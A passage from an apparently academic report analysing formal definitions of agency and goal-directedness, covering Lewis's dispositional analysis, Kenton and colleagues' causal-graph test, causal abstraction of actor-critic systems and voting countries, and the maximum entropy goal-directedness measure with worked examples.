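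Lewis argues that many dispositions take time to manifest, so something can interrupt them partway. This answers a possible objection that the disposition would still have a moment to manifest before it vanished. Learning certainly takes time, so the collar only has to act before the mouse has finished learning.

The opposite case also occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes C. B. Martin's electro-fink, a device attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it is dead until then. Similarly, the rock in the pipe would appear to adapt if a plumber stood ready to replace it with a larger one when the pipe widened.

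Lewis solves this by looking for a property of the object itself. Roughly, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The collared mouse's ability to learn is such a property. If the mouse kept this ability after the cheese moved, it would learn to go the other way, so it is an agent. The rock has no such property, and the disposition to replace the rock belongs to the plumber. On Lewis's analysis, the ability to adapt would likewise belong to the thermostat's designers and not to the thermostat. This fits well with Everitt's distinction between proper agents and systems that inherit their agency.

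Suppose that, instead of a collar, the mouse wears a harness that pulls it along its old route regardless of what it has learned. The mouse keeps its ability to learn but still doesn't change direction. Philosophers call this masking, and their usual example is a fragile glass packed so well that a blow would not break it. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis's analysis does not solve this problem. Schlosser agrees in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* and proposes a further repair. Lewis preferred to describe the stimulus more precisely. A poison, for example, is a substance disposed to kill when someone takes it without its antidote.

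Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They say a packed glass is disposed to break only if struck without its packing, and they treat the finkish cases the same way. On their view, the mouse isn't disposed to adapt while it wears the collar. This conflicts with the idea that exact duplicates must have the same dispositions. But their answer is the useful one for predicting what the mouse will do with its collar on.

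The formal procedure can accommodate both answers if the model includes the collar. The mouse adapts when the collar is switched off, and the procedure draws an arrow if there is a response under even one setting of the other variables. The collar can cause the procedure to miss an agent only if the modeller does not know about the collar or cannot switch it off. For the harness, the model needs a different variable, such as the direction in which the mouse tries to go.

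### Agents that cannot affect their own utility directly

In one of Kenton and colleagues' own counterexamples, each of two agents makes a choice that affects only the other's utility, either alone or together with the other's choice. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that a farmer leaves grain in one of two fields every evening, hoping to keep a crow away from the crops in the other. The crow picks a field before it can see where the grain is, based on where it has usually found grain.

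On any given evening, the farmer's choice has no effect on the crops, because the crow is already on its way. There is therefore no path from the farmer's decision $A$ to the farmer's utility $U^A$. The farmer's habit does affect the crops, though, because the crow learns from it. If $B$ is the crow's choice, the influence runs

$$\tilde A \to \tilde B \to B \to U^A$$

Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels both $A$ and $U^A$ chance variables, so it does not identify the farmer as an agent. When it tests whether the farmer responds to a change in the value of the crops, it holds the crow's habit fixed, so it makes no difference where the farmer leaves the grain.

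This failure is more serious than the collector's, because no experiment of the prescribed kind would reveal the farmer. Kenton and colleagues exclude the case by assumption and leave the question of which agents learn to exploit such influence to future work. MEG has the same gap, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero whenever no path leads from the decisions to the utility.

The one-sentence definition handles the farmer better than the formal procedure does, because the farmer would behave differently if leaving out grain affected crows differently. A modeller could also get the formal procedure to count the farmer as an agent by treating a whole season's habit as a single decision, since the habit does affect the crops.

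### The assistance game

The procedure also miscounts the agents in an assistance game, another of Kenton and colleagues' counterexamples. In this game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer from what the human does. In their version, the human and the robot each make two decisions, and all four affect a utility that they share. The procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the utility, but it merges the human and the robot into one agent because terminal edges connect all four decisions to the same utility.

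Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish one agent from two. An agent meets this condition if its decision rules do not depend on one another in a loop. Suppose a human presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for tea or coffee. The right button for tea depends on how the robot interprets the colours, and the right interpretation depends on how the human uses them. This loop is evidence of two agents, because a single agent that remembered wanting tea would not need a code. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a forgetful person who leaves coded notes for later has to solve the same problem alone.

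The rule for grouping decisions can also split one agent into two. If a person's choice of breakfast and choice of chess moves serve unrelated utilities, the procedure assigns them to different agents. Kenton and colleagues justify this by pointing out that one can reason about such decisions independently, so no experiment could show that they belong to one agent. Both errors concern which agent a decision belongs to, rather than whether it is a decision.

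### A table with an entry for every environment

Suppose a toy mouse has sensors for $p$ and $q$ and a table that lists the better direction for every combination, with "right" wherever the two are equally good, so it always makes the best choice. Whenever the ice or the cheese changes, it reads a different entry and its behaviour changes accordingly. If we count only the rule it currently follows as its policy, and not the whole table, the mouse passes the terminal-edge tests.

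In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) used a similar machine to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. After each remark by the user, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges it to have "the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes all the intelligence it displays to its programmers.

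Block does not think this is true of every machine people design. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as we have ours even though our parents helped to produce it. By analogy, the toy mouse only repeats the choices of whoever filled in the table, unlike a mouse that worked out the better direction for itself. Lewis's analysis does not capture this difference, because the table is as intrinsic to the toy as a brain is to a mouse.

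The obvious reply is that no such table could exist outside a toy world. Block considers a rough estimate that his machine would need $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A table for changed environments would grow even faster. There are $2^{64}$ (about 18 billion billion) possible rules for how a yes-or-no outcome depends on six yes-or-no conditions. Any real table would have gaps, and an experimenter with a wide enough choice of interventions could find them.

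Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The same answer works against the adaptation definition if we read that definition as a claim about what it is to act for reasons. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's argument on other grounds. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it is unintelligent.

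A complete lookup table would get around obstacles as effectively as a planner with the same goal. Someone who wants to know whether a system will get around obstacles therefore has little reason to care whether it calculates its next move or looks it up. The table is a counterexample to the adaptation definition only if an agent must work out its own reasons.

### Which cases refute the definition

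The clockwork mouse shows that terminal edges are not sufficient for agency, and the farmer shows that they are not necessary either. The mouse with the collar is a counterexample to the one-sentence definition if we read the definition as a plain conditional about what would happen. The resistors are also a counterexample if we read it loosely and count any response to a change as adaptation.

The collector and the lighthouse keeper only limit what an experimenter can infer when a policy stays the same. The assistance game limits the procedure to cases where agents do not share a utility. None of these cases contradicts the main theorem, whose assumptions exclude the clockwork mouse, the farmer and the assistance game. The one-sentence definition therefore has to refer to an ability the system already has, while the formal test needs a standard of success and a way to recognise influence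 that works through habits.

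## How the choice of variables decides what counts as an agent

The modeller chooses the variables used in a formal test for agency, and a different choice can change the result even when the system being modelled stays the same. The farmer who feeds the crow counts as an agent only if the modeller treats a season's habit as a single decision, and the collared mouse counts as one only if the model includes the collar.

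In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint $B$, a workshop builds a thermometer $T$ from it, and $C$ records whether the thermometer reads correctly. The arrows are $B \to T \to C$. Three modellers describe this situation using different variables.

One modeller includes all the variables. If customers switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the old thermometers no longer read correctly, so the designer draws a different blueprint. The designer would also change the blueprint if the workshop started reading blueprints by a different convention, but only because the thermometers would otherwise be wrong. The procedure therefore labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility.

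Another modeller leaves out the blueprint. When customers switch to Celsius, the workshop makes different thermometers, so in this model the thermometer itself responds, and the procedure labels it the decision. The last modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness. The designer still changes the blueprint when the workshop's convention changes, but the thermometer is now the last variable this affects, so the procedure labels it the utility.

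| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer's mechanism $\tilde T$ responds to customers only in the model without the blueprint, because $\tilde T$ stands for different things in the two models. When the blueprint is included, $\tilde T$ is the workshop's rule for turning blueprints into thermometers, and the workshop keeps that rule when customers change scale. Without the blueprint, $\tilde T$ is the distribution of thermometers the workshop produces, which does change.

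More generally, if a model leaves out a utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly influence it as utilities instead. If a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions of the thermometer reasonable, since someone did decide to produce a certain kind of thermometer to get correct readings.

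A modeller can also miss the agent altogether. Suppose a model contains only the thermometer and the amount of dust that settles on it. The designer doesn't care about dust and wouldn't change anything if thermometers began to attract more, so the procedure finds no decision. Finding no agent therefore shows at most that nobody is aiming at the variables in the model.

### Sorting variables into events and mechanisms

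Besides choosing the variables, the modeller has to sort them into events and mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't say how. They point out that one can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. (Strictly, it rejects a graph without any mechanism variables, because every event needs one.)

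Their example is a mouse that can see the cheese and always walks towards it. If the cheese's position $S$, the mouse's movement $D$ and its meal $T$ are all modelled as events, nothing affects the mouse's policy, so the mouse is not an agent. But $S$ also determines how the meal depends on the movement, since the mouse gets a meal by going to whichever side the cheese is on. A modeller could therefore call $S$ the mechanism $\tilde T$ and treat the direction the mouse takes as its policy $\tilde D$. The arrow $S \to D$ then becomes $\tilde T \to \tilde D$.

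This arrow can pass the terminal-edge tests. For the action cut, the experimenter puts cheese on both squares or on neither, so the mouse's direction doesn't affect whether it eats. If the mouse goes left in both cases, its response has stopped, and the procedure labels its movement a decision, reversing the verdict on the same mouse. The habit would show up in a larger model, where the experimenter could also disconnect the mouse's position from its steps and would find that it still walked towards the cheese.

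MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining MEG on ordinary causal graphs, but its scores also depend heavily on which variables the modeller includes.

Ryan Carey's complaint that physical systems do not come already sorted also covers what a policy responds to. An action cannot influence the policy that produced it, so a policy can respond only to something that represents the action's effects, such as a memory of earlier results. To apply the definition to an animal, we would therefore also have to say which influences on its policy count as such representations.

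Commenting on the online summary by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov noted that their recommender diagram treats the model of the user's opinion as an ordinary event, though he thought it was clearly a mechanism. He also objected to mechanisms that nobody can change and that we know only through the events they produce. He thought such a mechanism exists only in the modeller's mind, so the arrow should run from the events to the modeller's belief about it. Leventov agreed with the paper's advice to include only mechanisms that the modeller can measure and set, but thought much of the paper contradicted it.

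Whether a modeller draws a variable as an event or a mechanism can affect what a diagram implies about a system. Langlois and Everitt had earlier studied agents whose decisions a human may override. They drew the agent's policy as if it were an event, with an arrow leading into it from the override. A reader could take the arrow to mean that the agent sees, before it decides, whether a human will override its decision. Kenton and colleagues redrew the policy as a mechanism. Their graph shows that the agent can learn how often humans override it and plan for this, but cannot see a particular override in advance.

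Tom Everitt replied to Carey that repetition provides a natural division between events and mechanisms. This settles the case of the sighted mouse if the cheese moves between runs, because the cheese's position is then an event. But if the cheese stays on the right for a month and then on the left for a month, calling its position a mechanism is just as natural. The modeller still has to decide how long a condition must last to count as a mechanism.

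### Four properties that depend on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no account of agency can avoid such choices. They divide a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde into four requirements: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a choice the observer has to make first, and they call these four choices together a reference frame.

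The boundary between agent and environment determines which system we are asking about. Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a program that learns with a neural network could contain the whole network or only its last few layers, leaving the earlier layers in the environment. Jiang showed in 2019 that where we draw the boundary can change important quantities, such as the program's optimal policy.

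An observer has to choose which causes to consider when deciding whether a system is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. If the model leaves out the wrecking ball, the observer can attribute the fall only to the wall. Abel and colleagues require an agent to be the source of its actions, and for this they rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that what counts as an agent depends on the variables in the model.

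We need a frame to attribute goals because any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To separate meaningful goals from empty ones, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help predict behaviour.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count. Abel and colleagues consider a policy that always gives the same output for the same input. This policy adapts whenever its input changes if any change in output counts, but it never adapts if only a change in the rule linking inputs to outputs counts. The same difficulty arose with the frozen network playing the slot machines.

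Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't formally define a frame or prove that agency depends on one, but their examples show that each requirement leaves room for choice. The argument about boundaries is less surprising than the others, because a person and a person with a stick are different systems and so can have different properties. They acknowledge that the boundary might seem to be a special case, but they think their conclusion holds without it.

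They also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which doesn't follow from there being several options. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's work could lead to a principle, such as choosing the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour. If that principle worked, the choice would not be arbitrary.

### Whether this makes agency subjective

Something can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger walking down the aisle of a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Likewise, once a modeller has chosen the variables for the thermometer, experiments determine the labels, and anyone using the same variables would get the same result. Dennett similarly held that how well the intentional stance predicts is an objective matter.

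Kenton and colleagues list several requirements for a good choice of variables. The values of each variable should cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. For example, a model should not treat "the mouse is on the left" and "the mouse is on the right" as two separate variables. Leventov thought this last requirement was too strict, because people with limited time to reason may do better with a slightly inconsistent model.

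However, these requirements do not always lead to a model in which an agent can appear. One reader of the paper gave the example of a model of the computer game Minecraft with one variable for the contents of each location. Players move around, so no single variable represents a player. To find the players, a modeller needs variables that summarise many locations, and has to check that changes to these variables correspond to changes someone could make in the game.

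If we know how fast a train is going, we can convert a passenger's speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the ground. We have no similar way of relating models of agents, so we can't tell whether two modellers are describing the same facts at different levels of detail or whether one of them is wrong. Everitt expected that a less detailed model would still show whether a system contained any agents, though perhaps not how many there were or which variables were their decisions, but he had no results to support this.

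### The actor and the critic

The number of agents in an actor-critic system, a common type of reinforcement-learning program, depends on the level of detail used to describe it. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose such a program controls a delivery van. The actor chooses a route $A$, which affects whether the parcel arrives early or late, $S$. The arrival time affects whether the customer leaves a tip, $R$, which is the reward. The critic produces $Q$, a list of the predicted chances of a tip for each route.

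The actor's utility is $Y = Q(A)$, the critic's prediction for the chosen route. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when its prediction matches the reward. Because the error is squared, the critic does best by predicting the average reward for each route.

Suppose customers tip 90% of the time when the parcel is early and 10% when it is late. The van arrives early 20% of the time by the back road and 70% by the motorway. Roadworks then reduce the motorway's rate of early arrivals to 10%.

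| | Chance of a tip by the back road | Chance of a tip by the motorway | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the roadworks | 0.26 | 0.66 | Motorway |
| During the roadworks | 0.26 | 0.18 | Back road |

The actor changes route only because the critic changes its predictions. If someone held the predictions at their old values, the actor would stay on the motorway and get tips 18% of the time. The graph therefore has an arrow $\tilde S \to \tilde Q$ but no arrow $\tilde S \to \tilde A$. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents, an actor with utility $Y$ and a critic with utility $W$. Neither agent has tips as its utility, although the program as a whole seems to pursue them.

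In 2019, Paul Christiano pointed out that a modeller might draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as machinery. The usual analysis of incentives would imply that the program is not trying to influence deliveries or tips, because neither lies on the path from the critic's predictions to its utility. Kenton and colleagues reply that this diagram is wrong because the actor makes decisions too, so an analysis designed for one agent does not apply. They also offer a simpler diagram, $A \to S \to R$, in which one agent pursues reward. They call it accurate but do not justify using it. Leventov also preferred a single agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice.

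### When a simpler model is accurate

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing explanation using causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model gives the same answers about interventions as a more detailed one. (Researchers also use it to relate the activity inside a neural network to a simpler algorithm.) To compare a detailed model with a simpler one, they specify:

- an alignment, which assigns one or more detailed variables to each simple variable, never using the same one twice and possibly leaving some out;
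- value maps, written $\tau$, which turn the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, as counting turns a pile of ballots into an election result;
- intervention maps, written $\omega$, which turn changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones, though they need not cover every possible change.

The simpler model is a mechanised abstraction if the following holds for every change $\tilde y$ that the intervention maps cover, and also when nobody changes anything:

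$$P_{\mathcal S(\tilde M;\,\tilde y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{\mathcal S(\tilde M^*;\,\omega(\tilde y))}(V^*)$$

Here $V$ and $\tilde M$ are the events and mechanisms of the detailed model, asterisks mark those of the simpler one, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of solutions, such as the equilibria of a game. We compute the left-hand side by making the change in the detailed model, letting every agent respond and then summarising the result. We compute the right-hand side by translating the change first and then making it in the simpler model, and the two results must match. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

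In the case of the van, the simpler model keeps $A$, $S$ and $R$ and drops $Q$, $Y$ and $W$. The maps leave the remaining values and mechanisms as they are. Let $s_a$ be the chance of arriving early by route $a$, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the chances of a tip for early and late parcels. The chance of a tip is then

$$s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a) r_0$$

In the detailed model, the critic calculates this number for each route and the actor picks the route with the larger one. In the simpler model, a single agent compares the numbers directly. If both models break ties the same way, they agree for every possible $s_a$, $r_1$ and $r_0$, so the simpler model is a strong abstraction.

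By Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, the simpler model's decision $A^*$ belongs to an agent with reward as its utility, because it is a best response under every setting of the other mechanisms. The agent is also non-trivial. Formally, this means that there are two settings $\tilde c$ and $\tilde c'$ of the other mechanisms for which

$$P_{\tilde c}(A^* \mid \mathrm{Pa}_{A^*}) \neq P_{\tilde c'}(A^* \mid \mathrm{Pa}_{A^*})$$

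where $\mathrm{Pa}_{A^*}$ is whatever the agent observes before choosing. The roads before and during the roadworks are two such settings.

This justifies the simpler diagram only for the changes that the maps cover. Freezing the critic's predictions, for example, has no counterpart in the simpler model, and it would stop the van from pursuing tips effectively. The result also assumes that both parts have finished learning. Jørgensen and colleagues note that programs learning at the same time can keep cycling instead of settling, which their models do not capture.

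Agents that share a goal do not necessarily form a single agent. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés without consulting each other. Meeting at the better café is worth 2 to each, meeting at the worse one is worth 1, and not meeting is worth 0. If each makes a best response to the other, they can end up together at either café, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the better one. The sets of solutions differ, so the single-agent model is not an abstraction of the two-friend model.

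The result changes if each friend chooses assuming that the other will follow. Both then go to the better café, and the single-agent model is accurate. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would merge the friends in either case, as it merges the human and the robot in the assistance game, because its only criterion for merging is a shared utility.

### Whether fixed parts can form an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems might combine into an agent with goals that none of them has. They state a proposition that is meant to rule out some cases of this. Suppose the simpler model is a strong abstraction and contains a variable $S^*$. According to the proposition, $S^*$ does not belong to a non-trivial agent if:

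1. the value maps for the inputs of $S^*$ never merge different detailed values into one, so no information about the inputs is lost;
2. each detailed mechanism behind $S^*$ is constant, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof takes any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simpler model. Since the abstraction is strong, each one results from some change to the detailed model. The detailed mechanisms behind $S^*$ stay the same, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. No information about the inputs has been lost, so the simpler model's responses are also the same in both settings.

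How a model describes a thermostat's inputs can affect whether the heater counts as an agent. Suppose the thermostat always turns the heater on in cold weather and leaves it off in mild or hot weather. A simpler model might merge cold and mild days into "not hot". In winter, 90% of these days are cold, so the heater is on for 90% of them. In spring, only 20% are cold, so it is on for 20%. In the simpler model, the heater's rule seems to change with the seasons, although the thermostat's rule stays the same. If we choose a utility function that gives every outcome the same score, the heater even counts as a non-trivial agent in this model.

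Leaving out an input can have the same effect as merging its values, and the proposition as stated does not exclude this. In the thermometer counterexample, the detailed model contains the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness, and the simpler model leaves out the blueprint. The first condition holds trivially because the thermometer has no inputs in the simpler model, and the second holds because the workshop always reads blueprints in the same way.

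The abstraction is also strong. Telling the workshop to build Celsius thermometers regardless of the blueprint corresponds to setting the thermometer's mechanism to Celsius in the simpler model, and the same works for Fahrenheit. Yet when customers change scale, the thermometer changes to suit them, so it is a non-trivial agent with correctness as its utility. The proof fails here because it does not account for the designer changing a blueprint that the simpler model leaves out. It also requires that the simpler model keep everything that directly influences the parts behind $S^*$.

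The frozen network with the slot machines is a similar case. If we treat its whole table as its policy, the detailed model contains no agent, because the table never changes. But a model that leaves out the previous round includes only the network's preference between the machines, which responds to the payoffs. A less detailed model can therefore contain an agent even when the detailed one does not, contrary to what Everitt expected.

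The proposition is still useful with the extra condition, because it means that parts that never adapt cannot form a non-trivial agent as long as the description includes everything they respond to. The proposition does not apply to groups whose members learn or plan, and Jørgensen and colleagues say that a fuller theory of when agents emerge is still needed.

### Countries as agents

Few real groups will satisfy the abstraction condition exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how nearly it holds. They simulate five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that vote on how much to pollute. If country $c$ pollutes by $q_c$ and all five together by $Q_W$, citizen $i$ of that country has the utility

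$$a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2$$

Each citizen therefore benefits from some pollution at home but suffers from the total. An intervention lowers $a_{ci}$ for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and the countries then reach a new equilibrium.

The simpler model replaces all the citizens of a country with one agent. Its utility has the same form, with $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ in place of the citizens' numbers, so its best response is

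$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q_W$$

Whether this works should depend on how a country combines its citizens' wishes. Imagine a country of three people who would choose pollution levels of 2, 3 and 7 if they ignored the rest of the world. The simulation compares three voting rules:

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. If all three people have the same $b$, this is the average, 4.
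- Under median voting, the country chooses the middle level, 3.
- Under a random dictator, the country draws one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants, so the level may be 2, 3 or 7.

For VCG and median voting, Jørgensen and colleagues first changed preferences only in the other countries, to estimate how strongly each country reacts to total pollution. For the random dictator, they used the average of the citizens' own values instead. They then trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in each country's $A_c/B_c$. Finally, they tested its predictions on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution levels that occur without any intervention. The errors are averages over the interventions, added up over the five countries:

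| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The VCG result mainly tests the neural network. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same form as the country's utility, so the country must behave exactly like one agent. The remaining error comes from imperfect estimates. The median voting result is more informative, because the middle voter's choice need not match that of an agent with this kind of utility.

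Under the random dictator rule, a country does exactly what one rational citizen wants in each draw, but the next draw may pick someone with very different preferences. The result therefore does not show that these countries behave irrationally. The baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, which suggests that the draws affect pollution more than the interventions do. The simpler model predicts a single level for each intervention, so it cannot capture this variation. The formal definition of abstraction compares whole probability distributions, and a model in which a country's utility varied at random might do much better by that standard.

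The baseline ignores the interventions, so it is also easy to beat under the other two rules. A neural network trained to predict pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without assigning utilities to countries, might have done as well as the agent model. Jørgensen and colleagues do not report that comparison, so their simulation shows that treating countries as agents can give good predictions, but not that it gives better ones than a description without agents.

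## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour

A prediction that treats a system as an agent is of little use unless it is more accurate than one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores such predictions against random guessing.

To measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, the modeller picks some variables in a causal graph as candidate decisions and adds a hypothetical utility that depends on other variables. Kenton and colleagues treat the utility as a variable in the graph, such as the cheese, whereas MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a mental state that an observer ascribes to the system. The second treatment is closer to Dennett's view.

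### From a goal to a prediction

To test whether a mouse wants cheese, we first need to know how a mouse that wants cheese would behave. We could say that it would always make the best choice, but then a single mistake would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence:

1. List all the expected utilities that some policy could attain, from the worst to the best.
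2. For each of these levels, find the policy that attains it with the most random choices.
3. Find which of the resulting policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the score that a uniform guess would get.

A mouse can get the cheese 80% of the time in many ways. For example, it could go to the cheese every time the cheese is on the right and 60% of the time the cheese is on the left, or 80% of the time on either side. Wanting cheese gives no reason to treat the two sides differently, so the second policy, which is also the more random, is the better model of a mouse that wants cheese and sometimes errs.

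Choosing the most random policy applies the principle of maximum entropy, which is to pick the probability distribution that meets the known constraints and otherwise assumes as little as possible. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions another justification. If an adversary could choose the true distribution from all those that meet the constraints, predicting the one with the highest entropy would minimise the expected error.

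The entropy of a policy $\pi$ is

$$H_\pi(\mathbf D \,\|\, \mathrm{Pa}_{\mathbf D}) = -\sum_{D \in \mathbf D} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)\big]$$

where $\mathbf D$ is the set of decisions and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before making decision $D$. With natural logarithms, the even-handed mouse has an entropy of 0.50 and the lopsided one has 0.34. The formula counts only the randomness in the choices and ignores randomness in the world. Gleave and Toyer explain that counting both would bias the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. For example, it would expect mice to prefer slippery ice just because nobody can tell where they will end up.

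Let $\Pi_{\mathcal U}$ be the set of most random policies for the utility function $\mathcal U$, one or more for each attainable level. The goal-directedness of $\pi$ with respect to $\mathcal U$ is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal U}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D \in \mathbf D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

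- $\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)$ scores the prediction. It is 0 if the model was certain of the choice that the system made, and it becomes more negative the less likely the model thought that choice was.
- $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options, so the second logarithm is the score of someone who thinks all options equally likely.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over what the system actually does, and the sum adds up its decisions.
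- The maximum selects the level of competence that fits the system best.

### The mouse that is right 80% of the time

MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random policies for this utility all have the same form, in which the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ represents the mouse's competence. The mouse moves at random when $\beta$ is zero and makes fewer mistakes as $\beta$ grows. Negative values describe a mouse that tends to move away from the cheese.

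To match a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, $e^{2\beta}$ has to equal 4, so $\beta = \log 2$. The average score of this prediction is

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$$

A uniform guess scores $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A perfect mouse has a MEG of 0.69, because the best model predicts its every move. The same calculation works for mice of any ability:

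| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | $\beta$ | Score of the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $\infty$ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.67 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0% | $-\infty$ | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the policy is goal-directed rather than random. Suppose the 80% mouse makes ten moves, eight of them towards the cheese. These moves are about seven times as likely under the goal-directed model as under random movement, since $e^{10 \times 0.193} \approx 7$. For a perfect mouse that makes ten correct moves, the ratio is 1,024.

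An observer who doesn't know the mouse's policy can replace the expectation with an average over recorded runs. With few runs, this estimate is too high because the observer picks $\beta$ after seeing the results, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. After one run, every mouse scores 0.69, since either a perfect mouse or a perfectly perverse one would have made that move. The error shrinks with more runs.

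The lopsided mouse, which never misses cheese on the right, also scores 0.19, although its moves are easier to predict than those of the even-handed mouse. We can see why by writing out the logarithm of the model's prediction when the system sees $s$ and chooses $d$:

$$\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal U \mid d, s] - \log Z_\beta(s)$$

Here $Z_\beta(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaged over the mouse's behaviour, the first term becomes $\beta$ times the mouse's expected utility, and the second term doesn't depend on its policy. Gleave and Toyer derive an expression of the same form for systems that make many decisions in a row. So once we fix the utility function and the environment, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. It measures performance on a scale that reflects how unlikely that performance would be by chance.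 A mouse that always goes right has zero goal-directedness towards cheese, even though it is completely predictable, because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse does.

### Rescaling, reversal and lack of influence

Utilities have no natural unit, so a good measure should not depend on the numbers we choose. If we replace $\mathcal U$ with $a\,\mathcal U + b$, where $a$ is not zero, policies that had equal expected utility still do. The most random policy at each level of expected utility is therefore unchanged, and so is the score. For example, scoring the cheese as 1 and no cheese as 0 changes the best $\beta$ from $\log 2$ to $\log 4$, but the model still predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 80% of the time.

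Simpler methods don't have this property. MEG adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer *which* goal a system pursues from its behaviour. The standard model in that field amounts to fixing $\beta$ at 1, and one could measure how well that model predicts the mouse. For a perfect mouse, it would score −0.13, but doubling all the utilities would raise the score to −0.018. For the 80% mouse, doubling them would lower the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a uniform guess.

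The same argument holds for negative $a$, so minimising a utility function scores as high as maximising it. Multiplying the utility by −1 turns one into the other, and changing the sign of $\beta$ as well leaves the model's predictions unchanged. To give minimisers a negative score instead, one can multiply MEG by the sign of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unif}}[\mathcal U]$.

The definition also explains why MEG is zero when the decisions can't affect the utility. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the model predicts with the most random one, which is the uniform policy. Its score is therefore the same as that of a uniform guess, and MEG is the difference between the two scores.

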